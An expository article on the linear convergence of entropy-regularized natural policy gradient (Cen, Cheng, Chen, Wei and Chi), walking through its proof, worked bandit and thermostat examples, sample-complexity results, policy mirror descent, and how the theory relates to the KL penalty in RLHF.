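# Yuejie Chi's theory of entropy-regularized natural policy gradient and its relevance to KL-regularized RLHF

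## Policies, entropy and KL penalties, and the natural policy gradient

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system takes actions, receives numerical rewards, and shifts its behaviour towards the actions that earned more. Many reinforcement learning methods do this by gradient ascent, including the natural policy gradient (NPG), which goes back to a 2002 paper by Sham Kakade. Practitioners often add an entropy bonus, an extra reward for behaving randomly, because it seemed to speed up learning in experiments, but the theory lagged behind. Cen, Cheng and colleagues (2020) proved in *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization* that NPG with an entropy bonus converges at a linear rate, meaning that the bound on the remaining error shrinks by a fixed factor at every step. Their proof covers problems small enough to write down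 as a table. The method converges to the best policy for the reward with the bonus included, which is slightly different from the best policy for the reward alone.

Shicong Cen, Yuting Wei and Yuejie Chi at Carnegie Mellon wrote the paper with Chen Cheng at Stanford and Yuxin Chen at Princeton. The paper is not about language models, but people connect it to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training stage that helped turn raw text predictors into assistants such as ChatGPT. RLHF maximizes a reward minus a penalty for drifting away from a starting model. The penalty is a KL divergence. KL(p‖q) is the average of log(p/q) under distribution p, and it is zero only when p and q agree. Because this penalty contains an entropy term, the RLHF objective has nearly the same form as the paper's, which raises the question of how much of the proof carries over.

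### The decision problem

The theorem concerns a discounted Markov decision process, the standard model of repeated choice. The process has a set S of states, a set A of actions, a probability P(s′|s,a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward r(s,a), which Cen and colleagues assume lies between 0 and 1. A discount factor γ, below one, multiplies a reward t steps away by γ^t.

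*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) illustrates the model with a thermostat that earns a reward whenever the room is close to its target temperature. In a simpler version, the room has two states, cold and comfortable. Switching the heater on always makes the next state comfortable, and switching it off always makes the next state cold. A comfortable step earns 1, a cold step earns 0, and γ is 0.9.

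A policy π is a rule that gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. "Always on" is a policy; so is "toss a coin". The value function V^π(s) is the expected discounted reward from state s onwards under that policy:

V^π(s) = E[ Σ_t γ^t r(s_t, a_t) | s_0 = s ]

Under the "always on" policy, a comfortable room has value 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and a cold room has value 9 because the rewards start one step later. The Q-function Q^π(s,a) is the value of state s when the first action is fixed to a and π chooses every action after that. Here Q(cold, on) is 9 and Q(cold, off) is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so choosing "off" once lowers the value by 0.9.

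To improve a policy by gradient ascent one needs parameters to adjust. A tabular softmax policy has one free number θ(s,a) for every state-action pair, and the softmax function turns those numbers into probabilities:

π_θ(a|s) = exp(θ(s,a)) / Σ_a′ exp(θ(s,a′))

The thermostat policy has four parameters. If θ(cold, on) = 1 and θ(cold, off) = 0, the heater comes on in a cold room with probability e/(e+1), about 73%. Adding the same constant to both parameters leaves the probabilities unchanged, so different parameters can give the same policy.

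### The entropy bonus and its price

Entropy regularization adds τ times the policy's entropy to the reward at each step. Entropy is the average of −log π(a|s). It is zero for a policy that always takes the same action and reaches its maximum, log|A|, for one that picks uniformly among |A| actions (logarithms here are natural). The regularized value is

V_τ^π(s) = E[ Σ_t γ^t ( r(s_t, a_t) − τ log π(a_t|s_t) ) | s_0 = s ]

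and the soft Q-function, the regularized counterpart of Q, is

Q_τ^π(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E_{s′}[ V_τ^π(s′) ]

The soft Q-function leaves out the bonus for the first action, since that action is fixed, and counts every bonus after it.

Changing the reward changes the answer, so one has to ask what the bonus costs. Cen and colleagues bound the cost in a couple of lines. Write V(π) for the true value of a policy from a given starting distribution, π⋆ for the policy that maximizes it, and π_τ⋆ for the policy that maximizes the regularized value V_τ. The discounted total of entropy can never fall below 0 or exceed log|A|/(1−γ). Hence

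V(π_τ⋆) + τ log|A|/(1−γ) ≥ V_τ(π_τ⋆) ≥ V_τ(π⋆) ≥ V(π⋆)

The first step uses the upper bound on entropy, the second holds because π_τ⋆ maximizes V_τ, and the third holds because entropy is never negative. Since V(π_τ⋆) also cannot exceed V(π⋆), the unregularized value of the regularized optimum falls short of the best possible by at most τ log|A|/(1−γ).

The same authors use a bandit example, a problem with one state and no future, in which three actions have rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. The regularized optimum gives each action a probability proportional to exp(r/τ). At τ = 0.1 the probabilities are roughly 73%, 27% and 0.01%, and the loss is 0.027 against a guaranteed maximum of 0.11. At τ = 1 they are 43%, 39% and 18%, and the loss is about 0.20 against a maximum of 1.10. The bound is loose in both cases, but a user can still use it to choose a τ small enough for a given tolerance.

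### Why gradient ascent has no easy guarantee

The value is not a concave function of the parameters, so the textbook guarantee that gradient ascent reaches the maximum of a concave function does not apply. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) point out in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* that concavity fails even for bandits. For two actions with rewards 1 and 0, the expected reward is the S-shaped logistic curve 1/(1+e^(−x)), where x is the first action's parameter minus the second's. The curve is at 0.018 when x = −4 and 0.5 when x = 0. If it were concave, its value at the midpoint x = −2 would be at least the average of those two values, 0.259, but it is 0.119.

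Chi, Chen and Wei (2025) warn in their tutorial *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that the entropy bonus generally does not make the objective concave unless τ is unreasonably large. The bonus does make the optimal policy unique, but a proof of fast convergence still has to use the particular structure of decision problems.

The practical trouble lies in the flat lower stretch of the S. Plain policy gradient repeats the update

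θ ← θ + η ∇_θ V(π_θ)

with step size η. In a bandit this changes each parameter by η π(a) (r(a) − r̄), where r̄ is the current average reward. The factor π(a) does the damage, because an action that the policy hardly ever takes hardly moves, however good it is. Mei and colleagues give an example with rewards 5, 4 and 4 in which the best action starts with a tiny probability. Put that probability at 0.2%. The policy is then almost a full unit of reward below the optimum, yet with η = 1 the first update raises the best action's parameter by only 0.002.

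The delay can become extremely long when there are many states. Chi and colleagues report a construction in which softmax policy gradient without an entropy bonus needs at least on the order of |S|^(2^(c/(1−γ))) steps, for some constant c > 0, to reduce the error to 0.15. The method still converges eventually, but too slowly for that guarantee to be useful in practice.

### The natural policy gradient

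NPG corrects the step by multiplying the gradient by the pseudoinverse of a matrix F:

θ ← θ + η F† ∇_θ V(π_θ),  F = E[ ∇_θ log π_θ(a|s) ∇_θ log π_θ(a|s)ᵀ ]

F is the Fisher information matrix, and the average runs over the states and actions that the current policy visits. It measures how much a change of parameters changes the policy. For a small parameter change δ, the KL divergence between the old and the new policy is about ½ δᵀFδ. Plain gradient ascent measures a step by how far the parameters move; NPG measures it by how far the probabilities move. (The pseudoinverse stands in for an ordinary inverse because of the redundancy noted earlier: some parameter changes leave the policy as it was, so F has no inverse.)

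In a two-action bandit, let p be the probability of the better action and x its log-odds. The slope of the expected reward in x is p(1−p) times the difference in reward between the actions, so it is close to zero when p is. The natural policy gradient divides this slope by the Fisher information, which is also p(1−p). This leaves exactly the difference in reward, which doesn't shrink as p approaches zero.

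For tabular softmax policies in general the update reduces to a reweighting of the old probabilities:

π_new(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) · exp( η Q^π(s,a)/(1−γ) )

In the example with rewards 5, 4 and 4, a step size of 1 multiplies the odds of the best action by e each time. Starting from 0.2%, it passes one half on the seventh step. With the entropy bonus the rule becomes

π_new(a|s) ∝ π(a|s)^(1−ητ/(1−γ)) · exp( η Q_τ^π(s,a)/(1−γ) )

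The exponent on the old policy is now below one, which flattens the policy a little before the soft Q-function shifts probability towards better actions. Cen and colleagues proved that this algorithm converges at a linear rate.

Few people run NPG in this form on large neural networks, where F has far too many entries to store, so they use related algorithms instead. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), from 2015, limits the KL divergence between successive policies. In the tabular setting, it amounts to the update above with a search for the step size. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), from 2017, drops the matrix and clips the objective so that moving probabilities far in a single update improves it little. Cen and colleagues describe both as generalizations of NPG, but PPO is less closely related. Clipping serves the same purpose as the Fisher matrix, but the formula is different,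 so theorems about NPG don't automatically apply to PPO. This matters because, as Lambert recounts, most people associated RLHF with PPO or a variant of it when ChatGPT appeared.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

RLHF starts from a language model that can already follow instructions. People see a prompt x with two responses, y₁ and y₂, and mark the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, then learns to give each response a score r(x,y) that fits those choices. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

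P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂))))

If one response scores one point higher than another, people should prefer it about 73% of the time. The fit depends only on the differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score for a given prompt doesn't change it.

Next comes the reinforcement learning. With the reward model held fixed, training adjusts the language model π to maximize

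J(r,π) = E[r(x,y)] − β E[KL(π(·|x)‖π_ref(·|x))]

where π_ref, the reference policy, is normally the model from which this stage began, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty has a practical job. The reward model has learned from a limited range of text and its scores mean little outside it; the KL term, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it, keeps the policy near the region where the scores are informative and the language is sound.

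In the lecture slides *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Zhang splits the KL divergence into the average of log π, which is negative entropy, minus the average of log π_ref. Subtracting the penalty therefore adds β times the policy's entropy, so β plays the same role as τ. The subtraction also rewards the policy for producing text to which the reference model assigns high probability.

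RLHF can be described as a decision process in which the prompt is the state and the whole response is a single action. The next prompt doesn't depend on the response, so this is a contextual bandit, where rewards depend on a context seen before acting. Chi and colleagues treat RLHF this way in their tutorial. The theorem requires γ < 1, while token-by-token implementations, according to Lambert, usually set γ = 1 so that every token counts as part of the same action. Treating the response as one action resolves this apparent conflict, because there are no future rewards to discount and γ can be set to 0.

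This simplification makes the set of actions enormous. Early experiments at OpenAI used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and, for some tasks, responses of 24 tokens, which allows more than 10^112 different responses, far too many for a table with one parameter for each. The sandwich bound also weakens, since log|A| is about 260. A pure entropy bonus would favor a uniform distribution over all these responses, nearly all of which are gibberish, so it makes sense to penalize distance from a competent model instead.

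### Which came first

Those experiments predate the theorem. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (September 2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 with PPO on the reward r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)), where ρ is the original model. The average of this reward over responses is the objective J. They remarked that the KL term "plays the role of an entropy bonus", and credited the KL constraint to work by Natasha Jaques and colleagues from 2017 and 2019. On two tasks of continuing a text in a given style, people preferred a model tuned on 5,000 human comparisons to the untuned model 86% of the time.

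The first version of Cen and colleagues' convergence paper is dated 13 July 2020, ten months later. *Operations Research* received it on 5 August 2020, accepted it on 6 April 2021, and published it online on 2 December 2021 and in print in 2022 (volume 70, issue 4). The theorem therefore cannot have inspired the KL penalty in RLHF. At most, it helps explain why an objective with such a penalty is a good one to optimize. Chi, by then at Yale, does not make even that claim in her 2025 tutorial with Chen and Wei, which covers the theorem and RLHF in separate sections that don't refer to each other.

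## Why entropy-regularized natural policy gradient converges at a linear rate

Deriving the entropy-regularized update takes a few lines, and they already contain much of the reason for the fast convergence. Cen and colleagues start from the soft advantage of an action,

A_τ^π(s,a) = Q_τ^π(s,a) − τ log π(a|s) − V_τ^π(s)

which measures how much better it is to take action a now, bonus included, than to let π choose. For a tabular softmax policy, the slope of the regularized value in the parameter θ(s,a) is

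d(s) π(a|s) A_τ^π(s,a) / (1−γ)

where d(s) is the discounted share of time that the policy spends in state s. Multiplying by the pseudoinverse of the Fisher matrix cancels both d(s) and π(a|s). NPG therefore adds η A_τ^π(s,a)/(1−γ) to each parameter, plus a term that is the same for every action in the state and drops out of the softmax. The value V_τ^π(s) drops out for the same reason, which leaves

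π_new(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) · exp( η (Q_τ^π(s,a) − τ log π(a|s)) / (1−γ) )

Collecting the powers of π gives the update, with exponent α = 1 − ητ/(1−γ) on the old policy. It is easier to read in logarithms:

log π_new(a|s) = α log π(a|s) + (1−α) Q_τ^π(s,a)/τ + (a constant for the state)

Up to that constant, each new log-probability is a weighted average of the old one and Q/τ, so every update moves the policy a fixed fraction of the way towards softmax(Q/τ). Without the bonus, α equals 1 and each update adds a multiple of Q to the old log-probabilities, so they have no finite value to converge to.

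### One state

In a bandit γ is 0 and the Q-function is simply the reward, so the target softmax(r/τ) never moves. Take any two actions a and b and let x be the log-odds between them. The update is

x_new = (1−ητ) x + η (r(a) − r(b))

and the distance from x to its target, (r(a) − r(b))/τ, shrinks by exactly the factor 1−ητ. Cen and colleagues turn this into a bound on the whole policy. Write ‖·‖∞ for the largest absolute entry of a vector. After t steps

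‖log π_t − log π_τ⋆‖∞ ≤ 2 (1−ητ)^t ‖log π_0 − log π_τ⋆‖∞

The 2 is the price of normalizing the probabilities.

With η = 0.1 on the three actions with rewards 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, each step multiplies the bound by 0.99 at τ = 0.1 and by 0.9 at τ = 1. Cutting the bound a hundredfold therefore takes about 459 steps at τ = 0.1 and 44 at τ = 1. From a uniform policy, the first update raises the log-odds of the best action over the worst by 0.09 at either value of τ, but the log-odds have to reach 9 at τ = 0.1 and only 0.9 at τ = 1. Stronger regularization is faster here because it puts the target closer, not because it makes the early steps larger. With η = 1/τ, the method reaches the target in a single step.

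### Theorem 1

With many states the target moves, because the Q-values depend on the policy and the policy changes at each step. Cen and colleagues' main theorem covers this case, assuming that the algorithm can compute the soft Q-function of each policy exactly. Let Q_t be the soft Q-function of the policy π_t and Q_τ⋆ that of the regularized optimum. For any step size in the range 0 < η ≤ (1−γ)/τ and every t ≥ 0,

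‖Q_τ⋆ − Q_{t+1}‖∞ ≤ γ C₁ (1−ητ)^t

‖log π_τ⋆ − log π_{t+1}‖∞ ≤ (2C₁/τ) (1−ητ)^t

C₁ = ‖Q_τ⋆ − Q_0‖∞ + 2τ (1 − ητ/(1−γ)) ‖log π_τ⋆ − log π_0‖∞

To bring the error in Q below ε, the method needs at most (1/(ητ)) log(γC₁/ε) steps. The numbers of states and actions affect this bound only through C₁, which is inside the logarithm. Chi and colleagues also give a version with an explicit starting error. If the method starts from a uniform policy, the regularized value after T steps is within 15(1+τ log|A|)/(1−γ) · (1−ητ)^(T−1) of the optimum in every state. None of these bounds has unspecified constants, which is unusual in this literature, so one can plug in numbers.

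### How the proof works

The proof begins by showing that no update makes the policy worse. The gain in regularized value from one update, for any starting state, equals

E[ (1/η − τ/(1−γ)) KL(π_{t+1}‖π_t) + (1/η) KL(π_t‖π_{t+1}) ] / 1

with the average running over the states that the new policy visits. KL divergences are never negative, and the coefficient 1/η − τ/(1−γ) is nonnegative exactly when η ≤ (1−γ)/τ. This is where the theorem's range of step sizes comes from. Since the value rises from every starting state, the soft Q-function rises for every state-action pair too.

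Improvement alone doesn't give a rate. For that, Cen and colleagues use the soft Bellman operator, which takes any table of Q-values and returns another:

T(Q)(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E_{s′}[ τ log Σ_a′ exp(Q(s′,a′)/τ) ]

The expression in the brackets is a smoothed maximum. It is the largest value of expected Q plus the entropy bonus over all choices of action probabilities in s′, and softmax(Q/τ) attains it. The optimal table Q_τ⋆ is the one that T leaves unchanged. If two tables differ by at most c in any entry, their smoothed maxima also differ by at most c, and the discount multiplies that difference by γ. Applying T to both tables therefore leaves them at most γc apart in any entry, which makes T a γ-contraction.

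At the largest allowed step, η = (1−γ)/τ, the exponent α is zero. The old policy disappears from the update and π_{t+1} is just softmax(Q_t/τ), an algorithm known as soft policy iteration. In this case the proof is short, because

Q_τ⋆ ≥ Q_{t+1} ≥ T(Q_t)

in every entry. No policy beats the optimum, hence the left inequality. For the right one, T(Q_t) is the value of following π_{t+1} for one step and then going back to the older policy π_t, while Q_{t+1} is the value of staying with π_{t+1}, which is at least as good. The new error is therefore no larger than the distance between T(Q_τ⋆) and T(Q_t), which is at most γ times the old error. The rate is γ whatever the value of τ, the same as for classical policy iteration, which has no entropy bonus and always switches to the action with the highest Q-value.

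Smaller steps need more work, since part of the old policy survives each update. The policy π_t is now the softmax of L_t/τ, where L_t is a running average of past Q-values:

L_{t+1} = α L_t + (1−α) Q_t

Its starting value L_0 is τ log π_0 plus a constant for each state, chosen so that L_0 would equal Q_τ⋆ if π_0 were already optimal. Cen and colleagues follow two errors at once, u_t = ‖Q_τ⋆ − Q_t‖∞ for the current Q-values and w_t = ‖Q_τ⋆ − L_t‖∞ for the running average. The averaging rule immediately gives w_{t+1} ≤ (1−α) u_t + α w_t. A contraction argument like the one above gives u_{t+1} ≤ γ w_{t+1}, plus a leftover from the starting policy that shrinks by the factor α at each step. Apart from that leftover, the pair (u, w) is bounded at each step by its previous value multiplied by the matrix

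[ γ(1−α), γα ; 1−α, α ]

The top row is γ times the bottom row, so the matrix has a single nonzero eigenvalue, γ(1−α) + α, which simplifies to 1−ητ, the rate in the theorem.

For example, let γ = 0.9, τ = 0.1 and η = 0.5, half the largest allowed step. Then α = 0.5, the matrix is [0.45, 0.45; 0.5, 0.5], and its nonzero eigenvalue is 0.95. If both errors start at 1, the matrix gives 0.9 and 1 after one step and 0.855 and 0.95 after two, and each later step reduces both by another 5%. Reducing them by a factor of 100 takes about 90 steps, compared with 44 at η = 1. With τ = 0 the eigenvalue would be 1, and this argument would not establish convergence.

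Convergence can be faster than the bound. In the two-state thermostat problem, suppose the initial policy chooses "on" and "off" with equal probability in both states. A comfortable room is then worth exactly one point more than a cold one throughout the run, so the soft Q-value of "on" exceeds that of "off" by 0.9 and the target for the log-odds stays at 9. With the same γ, τ and η, the log-odds go from 0 to 4.5, 6.75 and 7.875, halving the distance to 9 at each iteration. The bound's slower factor of 0.95 also covers problems in which the ranking of actions depends on Q-values that are still wrong.

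### Inexact Q-values and the last few steps

Outside textbook problems nobody has exact Q-values. Theorem 2 lets the algorithm use estimates, provided that each one is within δ of the true soft Q-value for every state and action. For the same range of step sizes, the method then converges at the same rate until it reaches an error floor:

‖Q_τ⋆ − Q_{t+1}‖∞ ≤ γ [ C₁ (1−ητ)^t + C₂ ],  C₂ = (2δ/(1−γ)) (1 + γ/(ητ))

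The bound on the log-policy has the same form, with 2/τ in place of γ. It is reassuring that the errors don't accumulate without limit, but the floor can be high. In the example with γ = 0.9 and τ = 0.1, it is 342δ at η = 0.5 and 180δ at η = 1. To keep the Q-values within about 0.1 of the optimum at the smaller step, the estimates would have to be accurate to about 0.0003. (A later analysis of policy mirror descent lowers this floor.)

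Theorem 3 is about the other end of the run, when an exact algorithm is already close. It applies only to soft policy iteration, and it requires that every log-probability stay within 1 of its optimal value and that the optimal policy keep visiting every state in the long run. Let μ be the long-run share of time that the optimal policy spends in each state, and let

e_t = (4γ²/((1−γ)τ)) · (1/min_s μ(s)) · (V_τ⋆(μ) − V_τ^{π_t}(μ))

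be the remaining gap in regularized value, averaged over μ and rescaled. Then e_t ≤ e_0^(2^t). If e_0 is 0.1, the next bounds are 0.01, 0.0001 and 0.00000001. The number of steps grows only like log log(1/ε), which is what people mean by quadratic convergence.

Soft policy iteration converges faster near the optimum because the gain from an update and the remaining gap have nearly the same formula. The gain is 1/η times the average of KL(π_t‖π_{t+1}) over the states that the new policy visits, and the gap is at most the same quantity averaged over the states that the optimal policy visits. Once the two policies visit nearly the same states, a single update closes nearly the whole gap. However, the region where this starts can be small. With γ = 0.9, τ = 0.1 and two equally visited states, e_0 drops below 1 only when the value gap is under about 0.0015, and rarely visited states make the region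 even smaller.

### How the rate compares

Without the bonus, NPG from a uniform policy and with a constant step size has the guarantee

V⋆ − V^{π_T} ≤ (1/T) ( log|A|/η + 1/(1−γ)² )

which Chi and colleagues credit to Agarwal and co-authors. Halving the error can take twice as many steps, so the number of steps is of order 1/ε instead of log(1/ε). A two-action bandit is enough to see that a better analysis won't remove the 1/T. If the rewards differ by Δ, the log-odds after T steps from a uniform start are ηΔT, and the loss is Δ/(1+exp(ηΔT)). For any fixed Δ this eventually falls exponentially. But for any given T there is a problem with Δ = 1/(ηT), and there the loss is still 0.27/(ηT). The slow cases are those in which two actions are almost equally good. Barua and Khodadadian (2026), in *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient*, prove a matching result for problems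 that end after H steps: with step size 1/H, exact NPG needs on the order of H² log|A|/ε updates in the worst case.

Increasing or adaptive step sizes also achieve a linear rate, without entropy regularization. Jalaj Bhandari and Daniel Russo proved this for exact line search in a note that appeared shortly after the first version of Cen and colleagues' paper, although Bhandari and Russo's bound on the number of steps is at least |S| times larger than Cen and colleagues' bound.

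Plain softmax policy gradient converges much more slowly. The (super-)exponential lower bound mentioned earlier comes from Gen Li, Yuting Wei, Yuejie Chi and Yuxin Chen (2021), three of whom also worked on the NPG theorem. As Chi and colleagues restate it, the bound holds for every γ between 0.96 and 1 once the number of states exceeds a constant times (1−γ)^(−6). It applies even when the algorithm has exact gradients, so sampling noise does not cause the slow convergence.

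Mei and colleagues proved that plain policy gradient also converges at a linear rate with an entropy bonus. However, their rate depends on the square of the smallest probability that the policy gives to any action during the run. Cen and colleagues point out that the analysis does not rule out an exponentially small value, so the convergence factor could be close enough to 1 to make the method impractically slow. The factor for NPG, by contrast, is 1−ητ, which is known in advance.

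### The changed problem

An obvious objection is that this speed is on the wrong problem, since the method converges to the optimum of the reward plus bonus. One can reply by making the bonus small. If

τ = (1−γ)ε / (4 log|A|)

and the algorithm brings the regularized value within ε/2 of its optimum, the policy is within ε of the best possible for the original reward. The cost of doing this depends heavily on the step size. With η fixed, the rate 1−ητ gets closer to 1 as τ shrinks, and the bound becomes

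(4 log|A| / ((1−γ)ηε)) · log(2γC₁/ε)

steps. The 1/ε is back, with an extra logarithm. At the largest step, (1−γ)/τ, the rate stays at γ and the number of steps remains of order (1/(1−γ)) log(1/ε).

With two actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, τ is about 0.0036. Reducing the bound by a factor of 100 takes about 2,550 iterations at η = 0.5 and 44 at the largest step size, which is about 28 here. With ε = 0.01, it takes about 25,500 iterations at η = 0.5 and still 44 at the largest step size.

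But a step that large with a τ that small is close to classical policy iteration, which already converges at the rate γ without entropy. The entropy bonus therefore helps less than "linear convergence" suggests if the goal is only to maximize the original reward. The benefit is clearest when people want to solve the regularized problem itself, as is arguably the case in RLHF, where the KL penalty serves a purpose beyond speeding up convergence.

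### How many samples

So far the cost has been the number of updates. When the transition probabilities are unknown, data may cost more. The standard benchmark is a generative model, a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action one asks about. Cen and colleagues combine Theorem 2 with a known result on policy evaluation: estimating the Q-values of one fixed policy to accuracy δ takes on the order of 1/((1−γ)³δ²) samples per state-action pair. Soft policy iteration needs δ of order (1−γ)²ε, which raises the power of 1/(1−γ) from three to seven, and drawing fresh samples for each of roughly 1/(1−γ) updates adds one more. Up to logarithms, the total is

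|S||A| / ((1−γ)⁸ ε²)

They call this bound "extremely crude". For the original, unregularized problem, any algorithm needs at least order |S||A|/((1−γ)³ε²) samples in the worst case, and methods that estimate the transition probabilities and then plan with them reach that limit. At γ = 0.9 the two expressions differ by a factor of 100,000. They left open whether entropy-regularized NPG is minimax-optimal, meaning that it also reaches the limit.

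Kozuno, Yang and colleagues (2022) came closest to a positive answer in *KL-Entropy-Regularized RL with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal*. They proved that value iteration with KL and entropy regularization matches the limit up to logarithmic factors, though their guarantee for the final policy requires ε ≤ 1−γ. The algorithm is related to NPG, but it takes one step of value iteration between policy updates, whereas NPG fully evaluates each policy. It also averages the sampling errors from successive updates, so they partly cancel, and the crude bound does not account for this cancellation.

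The evidence for NPG itself is incomplete. Jia and Lan's *Value Mirror Descent for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes policy optimization as behind value iteration in its dependence on 1−γ. Seven months later, Barua and Khodadadian showed that NPG can be nearly minimax-optimal, with order |S||A|H⁴/ε² samples and a matching lower bound. The fourth power of H is unavoidable in their setting because the transition probabilities may change at every step. Their result covers NPG without an entropy bonus on fixed-length problems, and they name the infinite-horizon case as the next step. The best bounds they list for policy optimization in discounted problems still grow as 1/(1−γ)⁵. These results don't settle the original question, but they make a positive answer look more likely than it did in 2020.

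The limit itself changes if the regularized optimum is the real goal. Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, shows that for small enough ε the worst-case requirement is then, up to logarithms,

|S||A| / ((1−γ)³ ε max{ε, τ})

An entropy bonus is the special case of KL regularization in which the reference policy is uniform. When ε is smaller than τ, halving the error takes about twice as much data instead of four times. Shrinking τ along with ε to recover the original problem removes this advantage, and the data needed again grows as 1/ε². Liu's method estimates the transition probabilities once and then solves the estimated problem exactly. NPG could solve it instead, since Theorem 1 applies to both the estimated and true problems. Reusing the same data for every update would avoid the need for fresh samples, which inflates the crude bound.

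## Policy mirror descent and the KL penalty to a reference policy

The update that Cen and colleagues analysed is also the solution of a small optimization problem. In each state, the new policy is the distribution p over actions that maximizes

⟨Q_τ^π, p⟩ + τ H(p) − (1/η_MD) KL(p‖π)

where ⟨Q,p⟩ is the average Q-value under p, H(p) is the entropy of p, and π is the current policy. At the maximum, the slope in p(a) is the same for every action, which gives

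log p(a) = ( log π(a) + η_MD Q_τ^π(a) ) / (1 + η_MD τ) + (a constant for the state)

This is the NPG update if the old log-probabilities have the same weight in both, so 1/(1+η_MD τ) = 1 − ητ/(1−γ). Solving for the new step size gives η_MD = η/(1−γ−ητ), which Chi and colleagues state in their tutorial. The weights on Q then match too. With γ = 0.9 and τ = 0.1, the NPG step η = 0.5 becomes η_MD = 10. As η approaches its maximum of 1, η_MD goes to infinity and the KL term vanishes, which leaves soft policy iteration.

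This kind of step is called mirror descent, a method from Nemirovsky and Yudin (1983). Each iteration replaces the hard part of the objective with a linear approximation and subtracts a penalty for moving away from the current point. In this form, the step size has no upper limit, and the entropy can be replaced with another regularizer, such as the KL penalty used in RLHF.

### A fixed anchor and a moving one

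Since H(p) = log|A| − KL(p‖uniform), the step above contains two KL penalties. They penalize divergence from the uniform policy, which is fixed, with strength τ, and from the current policy, which changes at every iteration, with strength 1/η_MD.

Of the two KL penalties, only the one to the fixed policy affects which policy the method converges to. At convergence, the new policy equals the current one, so the penalty between them is zero and so is its gradient. The limit therefore satisfies π = softmax(Q/τ), whatever the step size.

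Suppose a bandit has two actions whose rewards differ by 1, and the policy starts from even odds. With only the moving penalty and η_MD = 1, the log-odds of the better action grow by 1 at every step. With only the fixed penalty and τ = 0.5, they reach 2 in one step and stay there. With both penalties, they rise to 0.67, 1.11 and 1.41 in the first three steps and converge to 2.

The KL penalty in RLHF keeps the policy close to a fixed reference policy. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes it as acting like a "trust-region penalty", but that term better fits a penalty that keeps each update close to the previous policy, which corresponds to TRPO's limit and PPO's clipping. An RLHF run with PPO normally has both kinds of constraint. Weakening one is no substitute for weakening the other, because a looser clip lets the policy move faster towards the same optimum, while a smaller KL coefficient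 β changes the optimum.

### Lan's policy mirror descent

Lan (2021), in *Policy Mirror Descent for Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the entropy term with a general convex regularizer h. (Lan minimizes costs; the signs here are for rewards.) Each update of policy mirror descent (PMD) maximizes

⟨Q, p⟩ − h(p) − (1/η_MD) KL(p‖π)

The speed depends on how strongly convex h is. Lan calls h strongly convex with modulus μ if, for any policies p and q, h(p) exceeds the linear approximation of h at q, evaluated at p, by at least μ KL(p‖q). Both τ times negative entropy and τ KL(p‖π_ref) satisfy this with μ = τ.

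Cen and colleagues' proof rests on the contraction of the soft Bellman operator. Lan instead follows the value gap G_k and the divergence D_k = KL(π⋆‖π_k) together, both averaged over the states that the optimal policy visits in the long run. The key inequality is

G_{k+1} + (μ + 1/η_MD) D_{k+1} ≤ γ G_k + (1/η_MD) D_k

If 1 + η_MD μ ≥ 1/γ, the last term is at most γ(μ + 1/η_MD) D_k, so the whole quantity on the left shrinks by the factor γ at each step. For entropy regularization, Chi and colleagues also restate the result for smaller steps, with the factor max{γ, 1/(1+η_MD τ)}.

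When h is convex but not strongly convex, μ is zero and the argument guarantees only an error of order 1/k with a constant step size. Lan recovers a linear rate by adding a small KL penalty for moving away from the initial policy and shrinking that penalty over time. Strong convexity also reduces the number of samples Lan's method needs, from the order of |S||A|/ε² to |S||A|/(με), leaving out the dependence on γ. Liu later showed the same kind of reduction for KL regularization.

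### A divergence built from the regularizer

Lan's main version of PMD measures the distance between successive policies by KL, whatever the regularizer. Zhan, Cen and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Mirror Descent for Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, use the regularizer itself to define the distance. Chi and Yuxin Chen, who worked on the 2020 theorem with Cen, are also among the authors. For a differentiable convex h, the Bregman divergence

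D_h(p,q) = h(p) − h(q) − ⟨∇h(q), p − q⟩

is the amount by which h at p exceeds its linear approximation at q. Generalized PMD maximizes ⟨Q,p⟩ − τh(p) − (1/η_MD) D_h(p,π). If h is negative entropy, D_h is the KL divergence and the method is entropy-regularized NPG.

The choice keeps the averaging that made the earlier proof work. Write ξ_k for the gradient of h at the k-th policy (or a suitable substitute where h has a kink) and α = 1/(1+η_MD τ). Up to a constant for each state, the update is

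τ ξ_{k+1} = α τ ξ_k + (1−α) Q_k

So τξ is again a running average of Q-values. The smoothed maximum in the Bellman operator becomes the largest value of ⟨Q,p⟩ − τh(p), and the operator still contracts by γ. The same two-by-two matrix follows, and with it the bound

‖Q_τ⋆ − Q_{k+1}‖∞ ≤ γ C₁ ( 1 − η_MD τ(1−γ)/(1+η_MD τ) )^k

for any positive step and any convex regularizer, where C₁ depends only on the starting point and α. Under entropy regularization the factor in brackets equals 1−ητ, the rate from 2020.

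The extra generality matters for regularizers that are not strongly convex relative to KL. Examples are Tsallis entropy, which allows the optimal policy to give bad actions zero probability, and a log barrier that keeps certain probabilities below a limit. Zhan and colleagues tested both on random problems with 200 states, 50 actions and τ = 0.001. With Tsallis entropy, generalized PMD converged faster than Lan's PMD. With a barrier holding ten state-action pairs below 10%, Lan's PMD stalled at an error of about 0.01, while generalized PMD kept converging to the optimum.

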